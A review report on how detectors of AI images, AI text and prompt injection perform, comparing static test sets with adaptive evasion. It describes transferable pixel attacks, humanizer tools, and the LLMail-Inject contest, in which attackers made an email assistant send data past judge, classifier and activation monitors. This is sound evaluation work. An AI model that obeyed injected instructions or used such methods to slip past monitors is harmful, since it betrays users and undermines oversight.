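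The team preferred fakes it could trace, which gives fact-checkers a large influence on the collection. Five fact-checking organisations supplied 276 of the 600. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that spread widely in public, so the collection probably contains few images used in private, such as a doctored photograph sent to an insurer. Some labels rely on fact-checkers' reports of finding an invisible watermark, which favours images from generators that add one. The team used no detector to select images, but a fact-checker may have used one before publishing.

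As with other circulating samples, this selection could make the test either too hard or too easy. Of the 638 photographs, 565 come from five news organisations' websites, so the false-alarm rates apply mainly to professional press photography and could be quite different for pictures people take on their phones.

### Political images and commercial services

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 political images posted between 2018 and September 2025, most of them on X. The images come from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, whose staff monitor social media and news reports and add cases from other collections. Ten professional labellers judged each image without looking anything up. Specialists then checked the images on which the labellers did not strongly agree.

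Twelve detectors from academic research had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.75. Three from a US government research programme had AUCs between 0.30 and 0.57 and missed at least 81% of the fakes. These results partly reflect the labelling rules, which counted memes, cartoons and ordinary photo edits as fake, whereas the academic detectors were trained mainly on AI-generated faces. A fact-checker might want a tool that flags all of these, but a detector that misses a cartoon may still do the task its developers gave it.

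The better commercial services did well on the same images in September 2025. Four of the nine had AUCs of at least 0.94. Reality Defender missed only 5.5% of the fakes (the paper calls this the "false acceptance rate"), AI or Not missed 12% and Hive missed 18.5%, while a service named Deepfake Detector missed 58.5%. Calling every image fake would have been 86% accurate, which implies that the set had about 200 fakes and only 32 genuine images. On those counts, Reality Defender's 93.5% accuracy means it wrongly flagged about four of the genuine images, but 32 images are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate.

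*WildAIGC-Bench* includes no commercial detection services, so its falls of 21 to 70 points may not apply to them. Commercial services' scores can still vary widely between collections. Hive detected about 82% of the political fakes in September 2025 but only 30% of those in *VendorBench-100* in July 2026. Reality Defender's rates were 94% and 84%. The services' versions may have changed between the two studies, so the choice of images may not be the only cause of the differences. Deshmukh and colleagues call their images adversarial, meaning hard cases picked by hand rather than images altered in response to a detector. Across the five services they tested, detection rates at a threshold of 0.5 ran from 25% for Sightengine to 99% for Neural Defend, which also flagged three of the 21 real images.

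Lin and colleagues also tested whether the political images became harder to detect after compression, blurring, rotation, and changes to colour and brightness. For most academic detectors, the ratio between the AUC before and after these changes stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The researchers suggest that social media had already processed the images so heavily that a little more processing made little difference. Nearly half of the images were at 720p resolution, and another 40% were at 480p.

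Another possible reason is that these detectors' scores were already low. An AUC of 0.65 can fall only 23% before it reaches the level of guessing. But most of the general-purpose AI models in the study were also stable, including some with AUCs above 0.9, which supports the researchers' explanation. Results on other images also fit that explanation. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on images from the identity-verification company Sumsub. Its AUC was 0.936 on the originals, 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after downscaling. Running the images through a face-enhancement tool raised the AUC to 0.996, presumably because the tool left its own traces.

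A robustness test on images that have already circulated can miss the damage a platform does to a newly uploaded image. It also does not show how well a detector works when someone alters an image to fool it.

### Images altered to beat a detector

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows a detector's internal workings can calculate which tiny pixel changes will lower its score most. An attacker without that knowledge can do the same calculation on publicly available detectors and hope that the altered image also fools the one in use. Researchers call this transfer, and it produces images that evade detection.

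Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a set of images for testing transfer from 4,800 photographs and 19,200 pictures made by four open image generators. They used three attack methods to alter each image to mislead seven detectors at once. They ran each method with three limits on how far any colour value could change, which were 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255. Each method produced 72,000 altered images, for a total of 216,000.

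When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked a single detector using knowledge of its internal workings, with a limit of 16 steps, its AUC fell to between 0 and 0.05. An AUC near zero means the detector ranks almost every fake as more genuine than almost every photograph. This is possible because they also altered the photographs to make them look fake.

Attacks on one detector transferred mainly to others of similar design. Images altered to fool one detector based on a convolutional network, an older type of image model, lowered another such detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.01. The same images lowered the AUC of a retrained version of UFD by only about a tenth. UFD relies on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Images altered to fool UFD badly misled other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected the two convolutional ones. Every attack on a single detector left at least one of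 the other six almost unaffected.

Attacking several detectors together removed most of that protection. The team left out each of the seven detectors in turn, altered images to fool the other six, and tested those images on the omitted detector. At the 16-step limit, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Across the three limits, random noise of the same size lowered AUC by 10% to 16% on average, while the calculated changes lowered it by 65% to 87%.

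The drop in AUC varied widely among detectors that were not used to build the set. At the same 16-step limit, four simple detectors that the team trained fell from AUCs of 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Among five recent detectors from other groups, AIDE, Effort and DDD lost 20% to 25% of their AUC, while DDA fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15.

Eddoubi and colleagues report that such images also evade commercial services. Their example is a fake news picture that spread on social media in 2023. Sightengine's detector classified the picture as fake with 70% confidence, but as real with 91% confidence after it was altered using calculations on a different, public detector. This one example shows that alterations calculated on one detector can work against a commercial service, but not how often they do.

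The test is severe partly because the team saved the altered images without lossy compression and did not design the changes to survive a platform's processing, which might remove some of their effect. At 16 steps the changes are also measurable, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.63 (1 means identical), and the researchers do not claim that people would fail to see them. The test is too easy in another respect, because it is static and an attacker who responded to a particular detector could probably do more damage. The researchers therefore treat failure on the set as strong evidence that a detector is vulnerable, but do not treat success as proof that it is safe.

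Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tried to make the alteration more realistic by confining it to a strip at the top or bottom of the image, where a meme might have its caption. The strip covered 22% of the image's height. They also calculated the changes to survive simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. The attack used the internal workings of the detector, which they had trained themselves on top of CLIP.

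On unaltered images, the detector had an AUC of 0.996 and missed 5.5% of the fakes. When the researchers calculated a separate alteration for each image, the AUC fell to 0.705 and the miss rate rose to 78%. A single alteration reused on many images gave an AUC of 0.923 and a miss rate of 34.5%. The researchers do not state the threshold used for the miss rates.

The accuracy figures for these tests do not all fit.

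| Test | AUC | Miss rate | Reported accuracy | Highest accuracy possible with that miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.996 | 5.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Separate alteration for each image | 0.705 | 78.0% | 88.5% | 61.0% |
| One alteration for many images | 0.923 | 34.5% | 82.5% | 82.8% |

The last column relies on the researchers' description of their data as balanced, with equal numbers of real and fake images. A detector that misses 78% of the fakes catches 22%, so even with no false alarms its accuracy is at most (22% + 100%) / 2 = 61%. With that miss rate, an accuracy of 88.5% would be possible only if no more than about 15% of the images were fake. It also conflicts with the AUC, because a detector that reaches 88.5% accuracy at some threshold on a balanced set must have an AUC of at least 0.77. The miss rate and the AUC are compatible, so the accuracy figure is probably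 wrong.

The paper also gives a second set of results for the same detector and the same part of the image, with an AUC under attack of 0.938 and a miss rate of 35.6% (95% confidence interval 29% to 42%). These figures are close to those for the single reused alteration, so the second table may describe that attack, but the paper does not say so. Because of this discrepancy, the reported rise in misses from 5.5% to 78% needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

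Even if the figure is right, it may be a poor guide to other detectors. The fakes came from one generator and ten prompts. The photographs came from STL-10, a research collection of pictures only 96 pixels wide, and were enlarged to 224. Enlarging blurs pictures, so the detector may have reached its near-perfect starting score partly by learning to tell blurry images from sharp ones.

### Which drop is larger

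Four detectors appear in both the study of news-event fakes and the study of altered images, so the results can be roughly compared. The evasion figures are for changes of up to 16 steps.

| Detector | AUC, eight other sets → news-event fakes | Fall | AUC, unaltered → altered images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 → 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 → 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Effort | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.14 |
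| OmniAID | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DDA | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.34 | 0.59 |

Evasion lowers the AUC at least as much as collection does for all four detectors, and far more for OmniAID and DDA. But Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the genuine photographs, which someone spreading a fake normally doesn't control. Altering only the fakes would lower the AUC by less.

We can estimate how much less the AUC would fall if the attack altered only the fakes by assuming that the scores of fakes and photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the attack moved both curves the same distance in opposite directions. Altering only the fakes would then produce half the total movement. The AUC on the altered set would be about 0.70 for AIDE (a fall of 0.08), 0.63 for Effort (0.07), 0.45 for OmniAID (0.33) and 0.70 for DDA (0.23). Collection would then do more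 damage than evasion to AIDE, less to OmniAID, and about the same to the other two. The assumptions are crude, but the estimate shows that which does more damage can depend on whether the tester also altered the photographs.

A detector's score also depends on how much alteration the tester allows. DDA's published AUC was 0.52 with a limit of 8 steps and 0.16 with a limit of 32. No study has measured how much image quality real evaders are willing to give up, so there is no obvious limit to choose. The two OmniAID results seem to come from different trained versions, which would help explain why its starting AUC was 0.97 in one study and 0.78 in the other.

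For detection rates at a fixed threshold, the evidence on how test images were collected is much stronger than the evidence on evasion. It covers ten detectors and eight comparison sets, with detection rates falling by 21 to 70 points. The evidence on evasion comes from one small detector, whose makers report that misses rose by either 72 or 35 points.

The two drops also cannot be added together. The visual detectors caught an average of 28% of the news-event fakes, so evasion could lower that rate by at most another 28 points. The 28% may already reflect some evasion, because circulating fakes include whatever evasion their makers attempted, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues could record how many makers had tried. The drop on circulating fakes reflects whatever evasion people already practise, along with new generators, small edits and platform processing. The altered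 images show what evaders could do if they used methods that researchers already have. To separate the effects, a study would have to alter only the fakes in a circulating collection and run the same detector, at the same threshold, before and after.

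## AI text: plain output, imitation and rewriting tools

Researchers can isolate the effect of evasion more easily for text than for images, because they can have a model write a plain piece and an altered piece on the same subject and run the same detector on both. Two studies from 2026 did roughly this. In one, commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of AI text that imitated a particular author. In the other, they missed at least 96% of AI text that a humanizer had rewritten. Earlier tests had found that humanizers barely affected one of those detectors, Pangram.

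### What text detectors respond to

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two free detectors from academic research, work this way. Others are classifiers trained on many texts of known origin. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe how their company, Pangram, trains its classifier. An AI model writes a counterpart to each human text, matching its topic and length, so that the classifier has to learn differences in the writing rather than the subject. The developers then search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI and add them to the training data.

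What a classifier learns from this depends on which AI models wrote the counterparts. A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, which produces the kind of assistant most people use. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small open models. Each version continued a set of opening sentences, and GPTZero and Pangram scored the continuations. When the openings came from human texts, the two detectors gave the base version of Llama-3-8B an average probability of being human-written of 96.7% and 98.8%, compared with 30.3% and 17.1% for the instruction-tuned version. The gaps for the other model, Qwen3-8B, were similar.

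These are average scores, not detection rates, but they suggest that the detectors respond more to the habits left by instruction training than to machine authorship itself. Pangram's developers had left base-model text out of their training data because its quality was lower and few people use it. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, reproduced the finding on Pangram 4 and note that Pangram considers such text outside its detector's scope. A published detection rate for "AI text" therefore applies to text in the usual style of AI assistants. That makes little difference for an essay generated from a plain prompt, but it matters when someone changes the style.

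Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, separate a text's content (the events, claims and links between them) from its expression (the wording and structure). Rewriting mostly changes the expression. Their detector also scores a version of the text reduced to its main ideas. On humanized text, its AUC was 22.3% higher than that of the detector they built on.

The same rewriting can also affect two detectors in opposite ways. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite 92 passages of US government prose in a deliberately stereotyped AI style, then ran the results through a free humanizer. They asked Jev, a general-purpose model, who had written each text, and humanizing lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.86. Humanizing raised the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69, which is still too low for practical use.

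### The same subject with and without imitation

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested three commercial detectors on human and AI writing. The human writing was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors, split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All the passages were from before 2022, so they were almost certainly human. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each read samples of every author's work and wrote a new piece in that author's style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a prompt of only a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain pieces.

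Epoch AI used each detector's verdict at its default setting and counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss.

| Detector | False alarms (495 human passages) | Missed, plain | Missed, imitation | Imitated fiction | Imitated blogs | Imitated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero (model of 11 May 2026) | 0% | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
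| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Epoch AI paired each imitation with a plain piece by the same model on the same subject, which allows it to attribute the extra misses to imitation. Detection varies with the subject and the model, so comparing imitated scientific papers with plain blog posts, for example, would have mixed the effect of imitation with the effect of genre. Epoch AI also removed titles and shortened overlong pieces, because a detector might respond to format. Pangram caught all 297 plain pieces and missed 30 of the imitations paired with them.

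The pairs still differ in more than one way. Two stories about a lost dog can have different plots, and a model told to imitate an author is also given samples of real human prose. Xu and colleagues found that AI text scores as slightly more human when it continues a human sentence than when it continues an AI one, so the samples alone may account for part of the effect. The authors were also well known, and models may imitate them better than they would an ordinary student.

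A test that used only plain prompts would put Pangram's detection rate at 100%, which is 10 percentage points above its rate on imitations overall and 25 points above its rate on imitations of scientific prose. Pangram's own tests have the same limitation. *Pangram 3.3*, the model card by Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), reports that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts and 0.23% of 41,940 creative ones. The results for Epoch AI's plain pieces support those figures. But anyone who used them to predict where imitation would work best would have wrongly chosen fiction, where Pangram missed only one imitation in 99.

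Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces by Gemini (48%), and these made up more than half of its 30 misses. With so few pieces, the true miss rate for this group could plausibly lie anywhere between a third and two-thirds. Without Gemini's scientific pieces, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would be about 5%. Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's scientific pieces most often (39%), so no one model was the hardest for every detector.

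The miss rates on imitations also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted, since these make up 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32. A teacher would probably look into a "mixed" verdict, and counting those verdicts as detections lowers the miss rates to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or a little higher because several passages come from each author.

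Someone may ask a model to imitate their writing style because they want the text to sound like them, with no intention of evading detection.

### Abstracts before and after a humanizer

Humanizers had a much larger effect in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a University of Notre Dame study by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues published in August 2026. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They used Gemini 3 Flash to make three AI versions of each, one by revising the abstract alone, one by revising it with access to the article, and one by writing a new abstract from the article alone. They scored everything with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.50, ran it through the humanizer Undetectable AI (version 11), and scored it again.

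| Detector and period of the papers | Missed before, new abstracts only | Missed before, all AI versions | Missed after, all AI versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2, 2013–2015 | 2.6% | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| Pangram 3.2, 2023–2025 | 2.7% | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| GPTZero, 2013–2015 | 15.7% | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| GPTZero, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015, which predate modern AI writing tools. Both flagged some of the recent originals, but those authors may have used AI.

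The rates for all AI versions before humanizing are hard to interpret because two-thirds of the texts are human abstracts that Gemini revised. Whether a detector should flag such a text depends on what a school or journal allows. The revision prompts also asked for prose that sounded more human, so the revised abstracts were not plain output even before humanizing. The new abstracts are a cleaner baseline.

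Karr and colleagues report only a combined detection rate after humanizing, but that rate limits how many of the 336 abstracts AI wrote from scratch each detector could have caught. Pangram caught 3.4% of the 1,008 humanized AI versions from 2023–2025, or about 34 texts. Even if all 34 were abstracts written from scratch, its miss rate on those abstracts rose from 2.7% before humanizing to at least 90% after. The same calculation for GPTZero gives a rise from 15% to at least 88%.

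That gap gives people a strong incentive to evade detection. It also means that people who use AI lightly can be flagged more often than people who hide their use of it. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones when Gemini had only revised them, but fewer than 4% of the AI versions after humanizing. The revision figures may not apply to simple proofreading, because the prompts did not restrict Gemini to correcting grammar.

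Differences between subjects may help explain why scientific prose was the hardest genre in Epoch AI's test. Among the recent abstracts that Gemini revised without the article, Pangram missed 26% in chemistry and 30% in computer science, compared with 14% in political science and 8% in theology. Scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and general academic vocabulary, and lower for texts with more numbers and symbols. Epoch AI's scientific passages came from a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Subject can only be part of the explanation, because the detectors caught nearly all the plain scientific pieces.

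### Tests that found Pangram robust

A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists at the University of Chicago, had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. The human passages were news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages for any combination of genre and model, and it wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre.

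The economists then ran AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram's miss rate stayed low, but the other detectors did worse. According to the summary in Pangram (2025), Originality.ai's miss rate rose to about 5% on longer passages and up to 21% on shorter ones, and GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. GPTZero did badly against humanizers in both studies, so their results differ mainly on Pangram.

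*DAMAGE*, published in January 2025, shows how Pangram became robust. Masrour, Emi and Spero examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them into three tiers by how well their output read. They trained one classifier without humanized text and another with humanized text from only the top tier, then tested both on AI-written student essays before and after humanizing.

| Detector | False alarms at default threshold | Humanized text caught at default threshold | Humanized text caught with 5% false alarms |
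|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.5% | 34.5% | 60.0% |
| Classifier without humanized training text | 0.3% | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| Classifier with top-tier humanizers | 3.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Classifier with all humanizers | 6.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

At the default threshold, training on top-tier humanizers raised the detection rate by 24 percentage points but made false alarms more than ten times as common. When the thresholds were set so that both classifiers gave 5% false alarms, the gain was under 3 points. The benefit might be larger at the stricter threshold a school would need. Pangram reports that its commercial classifier caught 93.7% of humanized text, somewhat less than the classifier in the paper. The company says it has internal models that detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they flag more human writing.

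Masrour, Emi and Spero also attacked their own classifier by training a rewriting tool on humanized texts that the classifier had wrongly passed as human. This was an adaptive attack, but with only one round of feedback. The classifier still caught 93.2% of the rewritten texts at a threshold of 0.5. An ordinary humanizer with no access to the detector reduced detection far more at Notre Dame, so the 93.2% reflects a weak attack more than a strong classifier. A developer's test of its own detector is reassuring only if the attack is at least as good as the tools already on sale.

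### Why the results differ

The two university studies used different humanizers, and Pangram had trained on output from only one of them, at least at first. *DAMAGE* places StealthGPT in the top tier, whose output went into the training data, and Undetectable AI in the bottom tier, which the developers left out to keep false alarms down. On Pangram's own figures from August 2025, however, the choice of tool would explain only about 5 points of the roughly 90-point gap between the studies' results. Pangram reported catching 95.6% of StealthGPT's output and 90.3% of Undetectable AI's, the lowest rate for any of the 20 tools it listed.

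By 2026, both the detector and the humanizers had changed. In May, Pangram (2026) announced that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2, the version that Karr and colleagues tested. Version 3.2 therefore caught at most half of the texts in that comparison. Nine months before the announcement, the company had reported detection rates above 90% for every tool on its list. It may have switched to harder test texts, or the humanizers may have improved since Pangram last trained on their output. Either way, the company's own figures are consistent with a very large drop between the two studies.

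The studies also used different texts. Academic abstracts are short, averaging about 180 words in this collection, and scientific prose was difficult for detectors in Epoch AI's test. But Pangram caught 97% of the new abstracts before they were humanized, so the genre alone did not prevent detection. Short, technical text might still be easier to disguise, but neither study tested this.

The choice of threshold explains little. Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that best separated human from AI passages in each genre, using the same passages they were testing, which overstates a detector's accuracy. But for novels and résumés, Pangram's threshold was about 1.0, stricter than the 0.50 that Karr and colleagues used. Pangram still detected every AI passage in those genres before humanizing.

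Even with a lower threshold of 0.1, Pangram would have missed at least 60% of the humanized 2023–2025 abstracts at Notre Dame. Its average score on them was between 0.03 and 0.04, and if scores average 0.04, no more than 40% of them can be 0.1 or higher. The meaning of a 0.50 threshold also depends on the version. Since version 3.0, Pangram has trained its detector to estimate how much AI editing a text contains, whereas the *DAMAGE* classifier sorted texts into human and AI.

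Pangram's interest in good results can't explain the favourable findings of Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest. Karr and colleagues had free use of Pangram's service and still published very unfavourable results. A tester's aims can also make a detector look worse than it is. A journalist at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for kinds of text that Pangram misjudged and built a set of 588 samples around them. Pangram judged 86% of the samples human. That figure shows a real weakness but greatly overstates the miss rate in use, and the journalist was fairly impressed with the detector overall.

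The most plausible explanation is that Undetectable AI had changed since Pangram last trained on its output. No study has varied the tool, the detector version and the genre one at a time, so this remains an inference. Such results go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues used a public set of humanizer outputs from October 2026 that includes scores from seven commercial detectors. On average, those detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of 11 tools. StealthGPT's output, nearly all of which Pangram had detected in 2025, averaged 60%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Notre Dame, because the source texts were not the same abstracts and the averages include other detectors. Still, a detection rate for "humanized text" is hard to interpret without the humanizer's version and the date.

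### Pangram 4

Pangram released a new version shortly before the Notre Dame study appeared. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives it a false-alarm rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUC of 0.9916. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the false-alarm rate comes from a million English web texts and the miss rate from about 520,000 AI texts by 26 models. The AUC must come from other texts or a different score, because a detector with those two error rates on a single test would have an AUC of at least 0.9965. The company says the detector catches 98.83% of humanized text across 13 tools, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

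Outside researchers have largely confirmed the low false-alarm rate for web pages. In *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 pages from April 2019. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a period the researchers used as a human baseline. At the company's rate, the second test would produce about one false alarm, so two is consistent with that rate.

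The detection rate depends much more on the material. *IdeaLens* reports that Pangram 4 caught 100% of AI texts with look-alike characters, altered numbers or swapped synonyms, in tests of more than 1,500 texts of each kind. But these texts came from public test sets, and Pangram's model card for version 3.3 warns that benchmarks "can be trivially trained on" after their release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found a detection rate of 71% on AI text in languages other than English. Dhingra and Pruthi report an overall rate of 77% for ordinary responses by Claude Opus 5 to creative, medical, document-based and instruction-following tasks. Some of those responses may have been too structured for a detector meant for long passages in complete sentences. Both rates are far below the 99.7% in the technical report, even though neither test involved evasion.

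Suppose one AI text in ten has gone through a humanizer. At the company's reported rates, Pangram 4 would catch 99.6% of all AI text. If humanizers again became as effective as Undetectable AI was at Notre Dame, Pangram 4 would catch about 90%. Running Pangram 4 on the saved Notre Dame abstracts would show whether it can now detect text from the version of Undetectable AI used there, but people may no longer use that version.

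The detectors also change quickly. Pangram planned to withdraw version 3, which both Epoch AI and Karr and colleagues tested, at the end of September 2026. By November, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) was describing results from Pangram 4.1. That version's model card excludes AI translations and reference lists from its intended scope, so a school that translates essays before checking them could not rely on the published rates.

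### What rewriting costs the writer

A humanized text that passes the detector may be too poor to use. Karr and colleagues found that humanizing lengthened the average text from 180 to 229 words and made its vocabulary more repetitive, but they did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning. In *DAMAGE*, Undetectable AI's output read like the work of a primary-school pupil and contained typing errors. Pangram argued in 2025 that most of the humanized texts it missed were so garbled that a person would notice at once. If that was also true of the Notre Dame abstracts, many of the misses would do little harm, because an editor would reject the text anyway.

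Even the better tools usually make a text worse. Masrour, Emi and Spero had GPT-4o compare passages before and after humanizing and choose the more fluent and coherent version. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for top-tier tools, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the bottom tier. They used only 25 samples per tool, and GPT-4o's choices may differ from a teacher's.

Wang and colleagues tested whether 11 commercial humanizers preserve the facts in AI-written texts. They compared 33 texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles, with the versions the tools produced in October 2026. A program checked whether numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks had changed or disappeared. Twenty of the texts contained at least one such item, and each tool changed or removed at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

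Most of the alterations were to passages in quotation marks. Only 6 of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The other nine were things like sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion, which a humanizer can reword without making the text false. Counting only numbers and names, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of texts. Together, the 11 tools changed or removed about 12% of the numbers and 14% of the names.

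The checking program can wrongly report an alteration or miss a real one, and no human checked the results. A second AI system reviewed a sample of the alterations the program reported and rejected about one in six. In one case the program missed, a humanizer turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the number as kept because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

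Someone who compares the two versions line by line mostly loses time to these errors. A student who submits the output unread risks handing in a wrong date or a misquoted source, though a teacher may not notice the mistake. The errors could do more harm to a company that publishes humanized product information.

Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a tool evades detectors and how often it introduces factual errors, so a careful reader cannot count on such errors to expose the most evasive texts. Across the 11 tools, the correlation between keeping facts and evading detectors was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. The seven detectors gave WriteHuman's output an average 96% probability of being human, but the tool altered numbers or names in 11 of 19 texts. HIX Bypass averaged 77% and altered them in only 2 of 19. Undetectable AI averaged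 13% and altered them in 6 of 19, so its users probably had their texts detected despite accepting some errors.

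## AI agents: fixed attack lists and attackers who revise

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to read three hotels' websites and recommend one. One of the pages contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend that hotel over any other. If the agent obeys this prompt injection, the traveller has no reason to suspect it. Agents are vulnerable to this because the language model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has to work out which instructions to follow.

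A common defence puts a detector between outside material and the agent. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a typical one, which blocks any text it flags but doesn't monitor what the agent does afterwards or keep a record of earlier texts.

An injection that gets past the detector still has to sway the agent, so many tests report a success rate for the whole system instead of a detection rate. If blocked text can do no harm, then

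attack success rate = (1 − D) × A,

where D is the detection rate and A is the share of undetected injections that the agent carries out. A success rate of 2% could come from a detector that catches 90% of injections and an agent that follows 20% of the rest. It could also come from a detector that catches nothing and an agent that follows only 2% of injections. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the detector works.

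Shire and Kim run a static test with six kinds of injection. Testers who use an adaptive attack report the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts. That share means little without the number of attempts and a description of what the attacker could see.

### A public contest with an email assistant

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts.

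Each submission was an email to the assistant's user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. A participant succeeded if the assistant read the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent a message with the required content to the required address. In the hardest of four settings, the message had to contain a figure from another email in the mailbox. The first phase used two language models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and five defences:

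- A text classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, scored the wording of the email.
- TaskTracker compared a language model's internal activity before and after it read the email, looking for signs that the model had taken on a new task.
- A language-model judge received the email with instructions to flag any injection.
- Spotlighting marked the emails as outside material and told the assistant not to follow instructions in them. It flags nothing, so it has no detection rate.
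- The last defence combined all of these.

The organisers explained to participants how the defences worked. After each submission, they told them whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the address and content were right. Participants could not see the assistant's reply or its basic instructions. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

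After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors again on 25,323 emails from the first phase that had made the assistant use its email function. They set the thresholds of the classifier and TaskTracker at 0.99, where neither raised a false alarm on a set of invented innocent emails. The table shows those detection rates beside results from the first phase. The team figures are for the hardest setting with GPT-4o-mini, and the numbers of attempts are averages over all four settings.

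| Defence | Detection rate on replayed attacks | Share of teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker (using Phi-3) | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |
| Spotlighting | none | 52.9% | not reported |
| All together | 99.7% (the three detectors) | 16.6% | not reported |

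The judge missed only 0.6% of the replayed attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. Both figures can be right because a team could keep trying and needed only one success. At the replay's miss rate, 506 independent attempts would give a team about a 95% chance of beating the judge, so the teams did worse than the replay figure would suggest.

The choice of replayed attacks also favours the judge. Abdelnabi and colleagues pooled attacks written against all the defences, and someone trying to beat spotlighting has no reason to make an email look innocent to a judge. Many of the attacks had also already failed. In the first phase, a detector flagged about 34,000 of the roughly 41,000 submissions that led the assistant to use its email function. Only some of the replayed emails are therefore adaptive attacks on any particular detector.

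The text classifier shows a discrepancy in the other direction. It let through 40% of the replayed attacks, but 40% of the teams never beat it, even though they could try repeatedly. Teams also had to get the assistant to use its email function, which it did for about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged and 4% of those that no detector flagged. Wording that gets the assistant to act may also make an attack easier to detect, although some of the unflagged emails were probably harmless ones that participants sent to see how a detector would react.

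The team figures cover only teams that chose to attempt a given defence, and the strongest teams may have been more willing to attempt the hardest ones. The percentages appear to be based on small numbers of teams (31.8% is 7 in 22, for instance), so modest differences between defences may mean little. The average number of attempts leaves out teams that gave up, and attempt counts varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge. Subtracting a team success rate from a detection rate would not show how much the detection rate is overstated, because the first counts teams and the second counts emails.

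### What changed in the second phase

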